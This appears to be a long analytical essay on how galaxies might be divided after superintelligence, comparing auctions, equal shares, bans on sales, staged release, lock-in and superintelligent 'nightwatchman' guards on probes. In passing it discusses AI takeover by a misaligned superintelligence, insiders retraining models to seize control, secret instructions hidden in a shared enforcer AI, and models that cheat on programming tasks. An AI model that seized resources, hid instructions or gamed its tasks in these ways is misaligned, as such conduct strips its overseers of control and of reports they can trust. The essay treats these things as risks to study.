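If nobody agrees on a better rule, resources may go to whoever uses them first. This could make a temporary lead permanent, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also warns. In the test population, people with saturating values have little reason to send probes to far galaxies, so those with linear values would take nearly all of these galaxies without compensating anyone.

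### Hubinger's four options

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has compared four ways to divide resources after an aligned superintelligence arrives, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people intended for it. He thinks it would be best to ask the superintelligence how to divide them. But a future division can only improve how people behave today if they think about it now.

One option divides resources in proportion to what people already control, above all AI systems. This happens by default if the profits from AI flow to its owners. A harsher version gives each party what it could win in a fight. Hubinger objects that the winners may do nothing good with their galaxies. He also thinks that expecting such a division does harm now, because it leads people to gather as much control over AI as they can and put less effort into making it safe.

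An equal division among everyone alive would give each person 2.5 galaxies. Hubinger objects that this would make present people oligarchs over everyone born later. Equal division would also reward anyone who won many converts, or had many children with the same ideals, before the count. One commenter defended equal shares, arguing that people alive now have every reason to pursue their own aims and that utilitarians should use their own shares for utilitarian aims. The commenter also thought too little time was left for birth rates to matter, which is probably right, but people can win converts much faster.

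Hubinger is more attracted to letting the aligned AI use everything wherever it would do the most good, with no special treatment for people who already exist. This removes the reason to compete for control but gives no reward for good behaviour, and present people may never agree to it. A commenter added that selfish people would have a strong reason to prevent it, since the AI might find a better use for the matter in their bodies. The sizes of the two groups don't determine the result. If the AI's own view of the good were linear, people with saturating values might not even get their 7 million galaxies.

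The last option rewards people in proportion to the good they turn out to have done. Hubinger thinks it creates the best incentives, though past benefactors might use their galaxies badly. Of the four, he would choose some mixture of this one and the AI's own judgement.

A commenter replied that its incentives can be terrible. Suppose someone can try a plan that has a 10 percent chance of saving the world and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. If they stand aside, there is a 15 percent chance that somebody else saves the world. Standing aside is better for everyone, but if the plan fails, nobody is left to punish the person who tried it. Let survival with an ordinary share be worth 1 to a selfish person, and survival with the hero's share be worth R. That person prefers the reckless plan if

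0.10 × R > 0.15, so R > 1.5

Extra galaxies will rarely be worth much to someone with saturating values, but a selfish person with linear values would value a share a thousand times as large a thousand times as much. The reward therefore mainly motivates the people it is most likely to tempt into gambling. The commenter suggested a fairly low cap, so that saving the world would earn about as much as being unusually helpful. In this example, a cap of one and a half ordinary shares would be low enough.

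Another commenter proposed giving everyone one share and taking part of it away from people who had endangered the world. Judges would then have to work out how much risk each person had good reason to expect from their actions, because a dangerous action that happens to turn out well looks harmless afterwards.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a more detailed proposal in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligent AIs then help governments plan the settlement of space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group moved its proposed galaxy auctions into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried policymakers in Washington would find them too strange.

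The scenario distributes claims widely and lets people sell them. One reader put each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which would be two galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply posted on LessWrong the same month, describes the other main features:

- Owners can exchange their claims for assets on Earth, so the rich can buy up other people's galaxies.
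- The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though its writers find even that somewhat paternalistic.
- A tenth of the resources could go to people who behaved altruistically.
- Governments could release resources in stages, with 10 percent at once, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on.

The share reserved for altruists could give selfish people a strong reason to appear altruistic. If one person in 1,000 qualified, 8 million people would split 2 billion galaxies and get 250 each, on top of the 2.25 that everyone would get from an equal division of the rest. The LessWrong reply calls such schemes unusually easy to game and describes this as one of the least likely parts of the scenario.

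Equal claims would also give large regions to people with dogmatic beliefs, religious or secular. The scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, but one reader thought this far from enough. Another answered that agreements to live and let live have worked better than wars over religion, and that the obvious alternative is a fight over whose values should fill the universe. If galaxies were instead divided among governments in proportion to population, a dictator could end up ruling a large part of space.

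### What a galaxy might cost

The value of a claim to someone who doesn't want it depends on what it would sell for. In 2026 the researcher Thomas Kwa guessed that an average galaxy would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. If markets grew a hundredfold before the auction, the top of that range would be $2.5 million.

Kwa gets the upper figure by assuming that the 20 billion galaxies together are worth as much as all the world's present assets, about $500 trillion. If he counts only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest, the price is $13,000 per galaxy. The lower figure, $250, is 1 percent of the world's assets divided by 20 billion. Kwa expects that if the galaxies sold for less than that, whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair and cancel the sales, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

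The price formula for N and D, s / (1 − s), gives almost the same range. If the side that wants distant resources owns 1 percent of everything, those resources cost about a hundredth as much as all the near ones, which matches Kwa's lower figure. If it owns half, they cost the same, which matches his upper figure. The price would exceed $25,000 if people who want far galaxies owned more than half of all wealth.

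Kwa holds the estimate weakly. The estimate assumes that ordinary people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the average. If only the very rich or AIs could do so, few people would own a galaxy. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in an AI company will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future.

Commenters on Kwa's estimate had similar doubts. One argued that a fortune can't be left unattended for long, and that managers or revolutionaries usually end up with it. Another thought that capital earns a return today because production needs it, and that its owners would lose this bargaining power once a tiny factory could build almost anything. One reply was that any faction with enough matter and energy would also have military power. That may explain why future owners could keep their galaxies, but not why they would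 be the heirs of today's shareholders.

Even if Kwa is right, buying galaxies may be a poor use of an altruist's money today. One commenter priced a millionth of the reachable universe at about $20 million, or $1,000 a galaxy, and thought some donations could do 100 times as much good.

### Equal shares that people can sell

In the test population, equal shares give people with saturating values 18 billion galaxies. People with linear values own $250 trillion of other assets. If they compete with one another and spend all of it on these galaxies, the price is about $13,900 per galaxy. An average seller gets $34,700 for 2.5 galaxies, which doubles the seller's wealth.

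If the first division had followed present wealth instead, the linear group would have started with 10 billion galaxies and spent its $250 trillion on the other 10 billion, at $25,000 each. Either way, the linear group ends up with nearly all the galaxies and the saturating group with nearly all other wealth. Equal shares that people can sell redistribute money much more than galaxies, because a seller who owns nothing else gets as much as a millionaire, whereas a division by wealth leaves the poorest with nothing to sell.

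Sellers could also do much worse. If the buyers agreed not to bid against each other and paid only $250 a galaxy, an average seller would get $625. The LessWrong reply compares AI 2040's claims to the vouchers that Russia issued after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

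One reader of AI 2040 expected the opposite problem, and doubted there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. If owners held out for $1 million a galaxy, $250 trillion would buy only 250 million galaxies, or 1.4 percent of those for sale. People with saturating values might well hold out, because everyone in AI 2040 receives a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million by 2035, and another $35,000 from selling would change little for them. A slight wish to keep a piece of the universe, or to be worshipped by its future inhabitants, could outweigh the money. Nobody knows how common such wishes would be, and they could determine what happens to most of the galaxies.

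### Shares that nobody can sell

The LessWrong reply's main objection to AI 2040 is that wealth when AGI arrives would turn into permanent ownership of space. The reply argues that unequal shares would matter because more resources allow a longer life, even if defenders are right that the poorest would be rich by today's standards and that luxuries soon stop adding much. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long.

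If the owner of one galaxy could store all the energy its stars will ever release, that energy could supply a human body's 100 watts for roughly 10^45 years. Only someone whose desire for life never saturates would find a thousand such lifetimes a thousand times better than one. But if that desire is common, many people in the saturating group belong in the linear one, and they would bitterly regret having sold.

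The reply therefore proposes making shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats Social Security benefits and most pension rights similarly, and it forbids people from selling their organs.

The table shows the linear group's share in the test population, assuming that buyers compete and that people with saturating values are willing to sell.

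| First division | Linear group's share before trade | After trade | What it rewards beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | Racing to launch |
| Present wealth, with sales | 50% | nearly 100% | Gathering AI and other assets |
| Equal shares, with sales | 10% | nearly 100% | Winning converts, gathering money to buy claims |
| Equal shares, no sales | 10% | 10% | Winning converts |
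| A tenth to altruists and the rest equally, with sales | 9% to 19% | nearly 100% | Doing good that judges can see |
| Past social value, with sales | Depends on who did good | nearly 100% | Doing good, or gambling for the credit |
| An aligned AI's judgement | Depends on the AI's values | No private trade | Influencing the AI or blocking the plan |

By linear standards, a ban on sales loses a great deal of value, because it leaves almost 18 billion galaxies with people who have little use for them. According to the reply, these galaxies probably would not lie idle, because an owner could have one mined and the output sent home. But for much of the reachable universe, the expansion of space will have made the return journey impossible by the time a probe arrives. A ban on leases would also be hard to enforce if owners could sell the output.

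A poor person with linear values gains no galaxies from the ban, because they would have kept their 2.5 anyway. The ban protects people who would sell out of ignorance or need, and those who would later change their minds. It might also protect everyone from very large owners. One commenter argued that people with more property use it to take more, by paying for favourable laws or by cruder means, so only a fairly equal division can last. This is a better argument for the ban than the one about lifespans, because it doesn't depend on how much life people want.

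The reply also warns that, in the years before the division, people who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives will take reckless bets and resist safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement describes the same danger in a division by bargaining power. But if people can buy claims to resources later, they have much the same reason to get rich first.

The reply accepts that large-scale redistribution of wealth will probably stay politically impossible. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people now defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, or because they hope to become rich themselves, and that neither reason would make sense once human labour no longer earned anything.

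### Releasing resources in stages

The reply's other proposal is to leave most resources unallocated for now. Governments would assign everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. They could then correct the mistakes of one round in the next.

Such caution has a good historical basis. *Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them with no maps and only the accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of that division.

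But 16.5 million of these shells would fit between Earth and the edge of the affectable universe. Outer shells are larger, so the nearer half of the shells contain only an eighth of the total volume, and governments would leave almost everything to the later rounds. AI 2040's version releases more at the start, but if each release came ten times later than the one before, the last tenth would not be released for 10 billion years. At the present rate of loss, 15 percent of the reachable galaxies would be gone after the first billion years, so probes would have to leave long before anyone knew who would own their destinations.

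Staged release also does little to prevent concentration if people can sell their future shares in advance. Even if they can't, each round of equal shares favours groups that grow quickly, as a cap on inequality would. If the linear group started with 10 percent of the population and grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it would receive 23 percent of the shares after a century and more than 99.9 percent after a millennium.

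People who can copy themselves could do this much faster. One commenter on the reply expected copying to break the scheme quickly. A single person whose copies doubled every year would outnumber the other 8 billion people after 33 years. People with saturating values would have little reason to copy themselves, but for a person with linear values it would be the easiest way to acquire galaxies.

The reply's writer suggested counting all copies of a person as one. But a copy that has lived separately for a century could fairly claim to be a different person. The commenter also foresaw people secretly raising many descendants to share their values. The writer answered that forcing values on them would violate the universal rights in AI 2040's epilogue, but ordinary upbringing would be much harder to forbid.

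A stricter rule would make a person divide their existing share among their copies and children, so a value system would gain nothing from copying. But newcomers would get only what they inherited, and present people would again be the oligarchs that Hubinger warned about.

### Enforcing the shares

A claim to a distant galaxy is worthless if someone else can settle it first. AI 2040's supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry "a nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which would stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

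Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why enforcement would have to be local. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to others. Forethought proposes that the AI on each probe keep a decisive strategic advantage within its own colony and let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. The AI could also stop owners from wasting energy in races to claim more territory.

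The same AI could enforce trades. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds for Andy, who lives in Andromeda, if Andy runs copies of Earl in return. Without a trustworthy observer, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for 2 million years before learning that Andy had cheated. Local enforcement would make long-distance sales much safer, which would help people with linear values under any scheme that allows trade. The AI could also enforce a ban on sales.

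The AI would have to watch large factories and check how colonists used their computers. Forethought's writers would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

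## Whether a division can be locked in

Even if a galaxy is guarded at the start, it could change hands a million years later. On Earth, wars, sales, inheritance and changes of mind have repeatedly redistributed property. A locked-in division would have to withstand all of these for longer than our species has existed, and over that long, even very small risks add up.

| Yearly chance that something overturns the division | Chance that it lasts 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
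|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Holden Karnofsky admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for societies lasting billions of years was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give a full argument that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though they don't claim that anyone will build one.

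They say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. By this definition, owners could keep trading galaxies after a division is locked in, as long as the final result depends mostly on what each held at the start.

### Goals that stay the same

A written treaty doesn't cover questions its writers never considered. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI that had spent years learning what the parties to a treaty meant could answer such questions, and people could store exact copies of it in many places.

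Copying also protects against errors. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases and a majority of five about once in 100,000. A single fire could destroy all the copies in one building, so they need to be far apart.

The harder problem is that an AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI whenever an important question comes up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If N and D disagreed about whether a gas cloud between two galaxies counts as near, several fresh copies could hear the evidence in different orders and compare their answers.

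Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure about the storage and less sure about the learning, because they can't identify every way goals might drift. An institution that feared drift could keep its AIs away from troubling arguments, or stop work in philosophy and technology altogether. That might well preserve a division, partly by preventing anyone from discovering its flaws.

N and D wouldn't need a common ruler to lock in a division. According to MacAskill, two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were built to uphold it. Such verification would require a much better understanding of how AIs work internally than anyone has now. With it, the parties could make credible promises that no court could enforce today.

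### Owners who do not die

Death has always limited how long anyone can hold power. A digital ruler wouldn't age, and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself.

Rulers who die could still design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator might not need to monitor the population. The same technology could entrench ordinary opinions without a dictator, if each generation made sure the next agreed with it.

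People might also fix their own preferences. In the early deal, N sells its distant galaxies to D and later regrets it. If N could ensure that it would never want those galaxies, the deal would be much safer for D. N might reasonably demand a lot in return for giving up the chance to change its mind.

It is unclear how much difference long life alone makes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Both could be right if most dictators fall before they grow old, while the few who last leave successors with different ideas. An owner who never dies would still need protection from coups and wars.

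### Defence and the end of outside shocks

If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, a condition international relations scholars call defence-dominance, whoever gets them first can keep them. MacAskill points out that the first allocation could then persist indefinitely, whether it came from a race, an auction or some principled rule. Owners could still sell or give systems away, and patient owners might gradually buy out the rest.

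On Earth, defenders have never had a lasting advantage over attackers. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented a way past them. MacAskill thinks such reversals could end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered every major technology it ever will. But nobody knows whether the final weapons will favour defenders.

Even a strong defence can eventually fail if attackers can keep trying. A defender who wins 99.9 percent of the time and faces one attack every thousand years has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. Defence has to make attacks require so many resources, or have so little chance of success, that hardly anyone tries.

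Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its civilisation for good. That is about one in a million per year, the middle row of the table, before anyone takes precautions. The worst asteroids and volcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, which an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive. Settling other star systems would reduce the risk further.

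Rebellion is the other shock to rule out. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. To keep that position, it has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, more than all the world's assets. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, and two decades at the slower rate would cut that to about $19 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need nearly this much surveillance.

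### From ten years to forever

Lock-in can begin without all of this technology. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a division can be locked in depends on how quickly the leaders' risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10 percent in the first term and halves with each new term, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 percent per term, they have only a 17 percent chance of lasting about a million years, even though each term is twice as long as the last.

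The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone intends to make a division permanent. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process. But he estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the present variance in how good the future could be, with most of the reduction coming from things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### Enforcement between galaxies

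If someone conquers Andromeda, they can use it for about 5 million years while the news travels to the Milky Way and a fleet travels back. The fleet may then face defences that nobody in the Milky Way could have foreseen.

Forethought's proposal to put a superintelligent guard on every probe would instead prevent theft from happening. The guards would have to prevent other harms too, because defence-dominance would protect a reckless owner as well as a peaceful one. Someone could create enormous suffering behind defences that nobody could break. It might even be physically possible for the owner of a single star system to destroy everything around it, for example by triggering vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light.

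Even small risks matter here because there would be so many settlements. If each of 10^21 star systems had a 1 in 10^18 chance of going badly wrong, about 1,000 would. Forethought therefore wants the guards to prevent the few gravest harms almost without fail. They could be less strict about lesser offences, such as avoiding taxes that might pay for shared goods.

The guards' perfect reliability also makes them dangerous, because if they enforce an unjust division, its victims can't overthrow it. Rules that are too broad could end moral progress, and people will find ways around rules that are too narrow. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the guards new rules, but anyone who gained control of those messages could rewrite the law everywhere. The messages would also take millions of years to reach distant galaxies, so the guards there would often enforce rules that people closer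 to home had already repealed.

It is also hard to decide whether all the guards should have the same design. Suppose any design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If all the guards share one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony is exposed at once. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 percent. Using several designs is safer if a failure stays local, but a single well-tested design is better if one rogue system could destroy the rest.

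Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But owners could then do whatever they liked in their own regions, including causing suffering.

### Whether anyone would honour the claims

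None of this helps people whose claims nobody respects. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it.

If a misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, human shares in AI companies will probably be worth nothing. Sceptics see no reason for it to hand the universe to people who might later replace it with another AI when it could keep the universe for itself. Even an AI that strictly respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away. Several misaligned AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, but that gives them no reason to respect humans' property too.

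The losses needn't be equal, because much depends on the AI's goals. An AI with a slight preference for leaving humans alone could give up the Local Group and lose almost nothing. N would then keep nearly everything it cares about, while D would get almost nothing. An AI without that preference would leave both with nothing, whatever their starting shares.

Some legal scholars want to change the incentives before any AI becomes that powerful, by giving AIs the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. They argue that humans and AIs would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. With these rights, the two sides could build up many small, profitable exchanges, which either would lose by attacking. This seems promising while each side has something the other needs, but it offers much less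 once the AIs can produce everything better and more cheaply by themselves.

Claims are more likely to survive if the AI is aligned, but that depends on what it is aligned to. An AI that pursued the good of humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

Those who expect property to survive usually imagine a different kind of AI, one that follows its company's published rules. The rules would require it to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. Existing governments and owners would then keep their institutions, because they benefit from them and nobody would have time to design replacements. Defenders of this view present it as one of several possible scenarios.

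The main objection to the claim that a division can be locked in is that a few insiders might change the rules. A chief executive who wanted personal control would have to replace the safety team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, retrain every important model and keep the government from finding out. Defenders of the claim think this would be very hard. Critics reply that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people, and that a company could act as a whole against everyone outside it. A small ruling group would need to buy off only a few others, and could leave ordinary shareholders with little.

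The two sides also disagree about whether today's training methods could produce an AI that reliably follows such rules. Critics point to models that cheat on programming tasks. One reply is that training had rewarded the cheating, so the cheating doesn't show that the models ignore their rules in general. That explanation of the cause is fair but not very reassuring, since developers could make the same mistake when training a superintelligence.

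Property therefore seems able to survive, but this is far from the default. Alignment would have to succeed in a way that keeps existing owners in place. If property does survive, a starting share can matter for billions of years; otherwise, influence over the AI's goals matters far more than wealth.

### What could still undo a division

Owners' values may change while their borders stay fixed. Under strong defence, an owner with N's tastes who came to want the distant galaxies couldn't take them, but might vote to change the guards' rules. Thorough reflection might also lead very different owners to similar conclusions, in which case it would hardly matter who owned what, even with the division still in place. Finnveden and colleagues accept that only institutions that refuse to reflect could then keep their different values.

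Promises can fail when the parties hand over enforcement to a shared AI. Before the handover, each party has to trust that the other has not hidden an army or put secret instructions in the AI. A party that is growing quickly has good reason to delay, because it can get better terms each year it waits.

A new weapon could also make attack easier than defence. This risk is greatest if people spread out before technology matures, since the guards would not know what to watch for. Forethought suggests delaying expansion partly for this reason.

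Competition could return from outside as well. Someone might escape into unclaimed space before the guards are ready and build a rival power there. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely cause of failure for an otherwise stable society, because the aliens might already be stronger when the two meet. An institution that had halted technological progress to protect its values would be especially vulnerable.

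### Settling early or waiting

The moral case against an early division is that it would make present mistakes permanent. People might allocate galaxies before deciding whether digital minds can own anything, or before most of the eventual owners exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how people could use safety to justify such a mistake. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would make the future 5 percent worse forever. If survival without that government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has one of 95.

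Waiting to decide would sacrifice very few physical resources, since only about three galaxies a year drift out of reach. Almost any improvement in the decision would be worth more than that. AI 2040 expects superintelligence to help define torture precisely enough to ban it everywhere, and an AI capable of that could probably help with many other moral questions if people waited a little longer.

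The drawback of waiting is that while nobody knows how the galaxies will be divided, everyone has a reason to become as strong as possible before the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it possible that groups would end up with territory in rough proportion to their power when settlement begins. One group might also become strong enough to impose its values permanently. MacAskill notes that holding back can look reckless to people of almost any ideology, since a regime they hate might take over later.

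A simple calculation shows how the two considerations compare. Suppose waiting would make the eventual division 10 percent better, but brings a probability w of a war that destroys half of everything. Waiting is better if

1.1 × (1 − w/2) > 1, so w < 18%

If the improvement is only 1 percent, w has to be below 2 percent. The case for waiting thus depends much more on keeping the peace than on how fast galaxies recede.

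An early settlement reduces conflict only if it is made before people know who will be ahead, or if it uses a rule they can't influence by gathering power. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* warns that a division based on power or wealth at the time of the settlement only moves the struggle to the years before it.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that a long delay may need more agreement than is feasible, because companies expect large profits in space and governments fear that rivals will dominate it. It suggests that deciding in advance how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons is more promising.

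### Agreements that expire

A middle course is to agree for a limited time. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming or settling space resources, and clauses that make important treaties lapse unless the parties renew them. AI 2040's staged release of shares is a related idea.

The effect of a temporary ban on settlement depends largely on what happens if the parties don't renew it. Suppose the ban expires after 50 years and galaxies then go to whoever uses them first. The party with the best probes by then can refuse to extend the ban and take most of the galaxies. If the ban instead continues until the parties agree on something else, any party that prefers an empty universe can veto settlement. Each default favours some party, so they would have to bargain over the default as carefully as over the shares.

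Renewals also give people something to fight over. Under the contest formula with m = 1, two equal sides competing for a prize each do best to spend a quarter of its value, so together they waste half of it. A renewal that reopens every share could therefore waste half of all resources. If it reopens only a tenth of the shares, the waste is about 5 percent of the total. To limit this waste, an agreement has to put most shares beyond revision, or at least beyond revision by force.

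Even a short agreement could become permanent if it gives an authority enough power to extend its own term. A government granted emergency powers for ten years, for example, could use them to secure another twenty. To prevent this, the parties would have to stop the temporary authority from controlling its own renewal, and each would have to keep enough independent power to refuse an extension.

Some actions can't be undone when an agreement ends. If a probe leaves at 99 percent of the speed of light, a recall signal sent a year later catches up with it a century after launch. Probes could still leave before anyone decides who owns their destinations. In MacAskill's description, they could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for instructions. A message sent 1,000 years after the launch would still reach all but a few thousand of the galaxies. This would allow galaxies to be occupied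 before anyone decides how to use them, but only if all sides trust the AI on board to wait.

Finnveden and colleagues see a case for institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For a division of space, this could mean permanently banning conquest and unauthorised launches while leaving most of the shares open. This is better than a treaty that expires, because nobody gets a chance to seize everything on the last day. But it still needs an enforcer that the parties can't corrupt, so it has many of the same dangers as the guards.

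N and D could make such an arrangement with little sacrifice, because N wants near resources soon and D can wait centuries for the distant ones and lose almost nothing. They could let N use the near resources now and leave the rest undecided. But the near resources include the Sun, and N could use its energy to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. D would therefore need a guarantee that it will later get the few hours of solar output needed to launch its probes. D and E have no solution that requires so little sacrifice, because both still hope to win every galaxy they leave undecided.

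## Whether each value system would get its own region

If N took the near resources and D took the distant ones, each would get nearly everything it wants. *Stratified Utopia* argues that humanity's real values could be divided in much the same way. Nardo multiplies the probabilities of four premises to get an estimate of about 5 percent.

| Premise | What it requires | Nardo's probability |
|---|---|---|
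| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Comparable influence | When the division happens, values like N's and values like D's have similar weight | 50% |
| Different demands | At that time, the two kinds of values still want different resources | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts, because values stay the same or because nobody can reverse it | 30% |

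In Nardo's account, values like N's concern the near future and physical things, and beyond some point extra resources do little more to satisfy them. Values like D's are better satisfied the more resources there are. They give all times equal weight and count simulated minds as much as physical ones.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The product, 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30, is 5.1 percent. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and later suggested "maybe 5-10%" in a reply to a reader.

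Multiplying the four numbers gives the probability that all four premises hold if each number is the probability of a premise given the ones before it. Nardo doesn't say whether the numbers are meant this way. If each was estimated without assuming the other premises, the probability that all four hold could be anything from zero to 30 percent.

The premises seem to be linked. An early division with a strong enforcer would come before people's wants had changed much, and it would be hard to undo. Suppose there is an even chance of such a division, and that it raises the probability of different demands to 70 percent and of persistence to 50 percent, while a late, weakly enforced division lowers them to 20 and 10 percent. The averages are still 45 and 30 percent, but the probability that all four premises hold rises from 5 to 7 percent. Other links lower that probability. A single ruler could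 most easily make a division permanent, but might also give everything to one value system.

### Whether resources would go to whoever wants them most

Nardo is most confident of this premise because all five routes, even war, seem to favour it. If fighting depletes each side's strength, N will use its strength to defend near resources and D will use its own to defend distant ones.

One reader expected any real war to end with the winner taking everything permanently. If N and D were the only parties, D would have little reason to fight. But D may also have to fight E for the distant galaxies. Whoever won that war would have far more weapons than N could resist, and could take N's region with little extra effort.

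The premise can also fail without a war. A majority could ban what D wants to do, or the law could give everyone equal shares that they can't sell. Humanity might go extinct first. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in their essay for Forethought that competition might shape the future without anyone choosing the outcome, much as natural selection shapes species. Because the premise can fail in so many ways, 75 percent seems too high.

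### How much influence each side needs

More people hold ordinary values than values like D's. Nardo thinks people with values like D's offset their smaller numbers by having more than their share of wealth, political power and influence over AI. Most people also hold both kinds of values, so even an autocrat would probably give some resources to each.

Some value systems might not get their own region, because one may already dominate or may soon do so. Very few people today want distant galaxies, so values like D's would lose almost any vote. Power could also become much more concentrated. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects rapid AI progress to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. A country's people would still hold both kinds of values, but a dictator might hold only one. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more likely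 than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

On the other hand, the division usually requires less than comparable influence. In the worked example, N needs about 1 percent of all resources in a competitive market, or about 2 percent as a fallback under Nash's bargaining rule. If both sides are very likely to have at least that much, the premise might deserve a probability of 80 percent instead of 50, which would raise the product to 8 percent. In a war, such a small share may not be enough, because a side two or three times as strong as its rival may be able to take everything.

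If an AI that wanted only paperclips held only some of the resources, it would compete with D for the distant galaxies, but N could still trade for its region. If the AI dominated, both D and N would lose.

### Whether they would go on wanting different things

Some wants can only be satisfied in a particular place. A pilgrim who reveres Mecca or the Ganges has no use for a copy in another galaxy. Nardo adds that someone devoted to protecting their family would resist any reflection that might weaken that attachment.

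Other ordinary wants could spread across the universe through careless instructions. Suppose someone who wants comfort and admiration tells a superintelligent AI to make them as much money as possible. Limited resources would satisfy the owner, but the instruction sets no limit, so the AI keeps acquiring galaxies. An AI that understood its owner well would stop once those wants were met. An AI that didn't might still sell galaxies to D at a good price, but if it reinvested everything, D would have to keep bidding against it.

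Status is a problem because people want to outrank each other, however much they already have. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Nardo replies that people show off expensive things, not heavy ones. If all the near resources together cost as much as all the distant ones, a galaxy in the Local Group would cost 360 million times as much as a distant one, so a rich person could show off better with a house on Earth. This is a good reply for displays of wealth, but not for contests over size. Nardo also argues that such contests waste resources without changing anyone's rank, so the parties would agree to stop them, but this works only if nearly all of them join.

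Reflection could make deeper changes to what people want. Physics has no special "here" or "now", and someone who thinks about this for long enough may stop caring whether a good life is lived nearby. People who spend years with AIs may come to value simulated minds as much as physical ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would follow their own reflection that far. They imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight. Few people would decide against buying the present for that reason. Explaining the conclusions of such reflection to people today might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

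This argument is persuasive for people as they are now, but less so for their descendants or for people whose smaller wants have all been satisfied. If the division comes very late, competition may also have eliminated most value systems that don't plan for the distant future. The 45 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the date of the division, and would be much too high for one 10,000 years from now.

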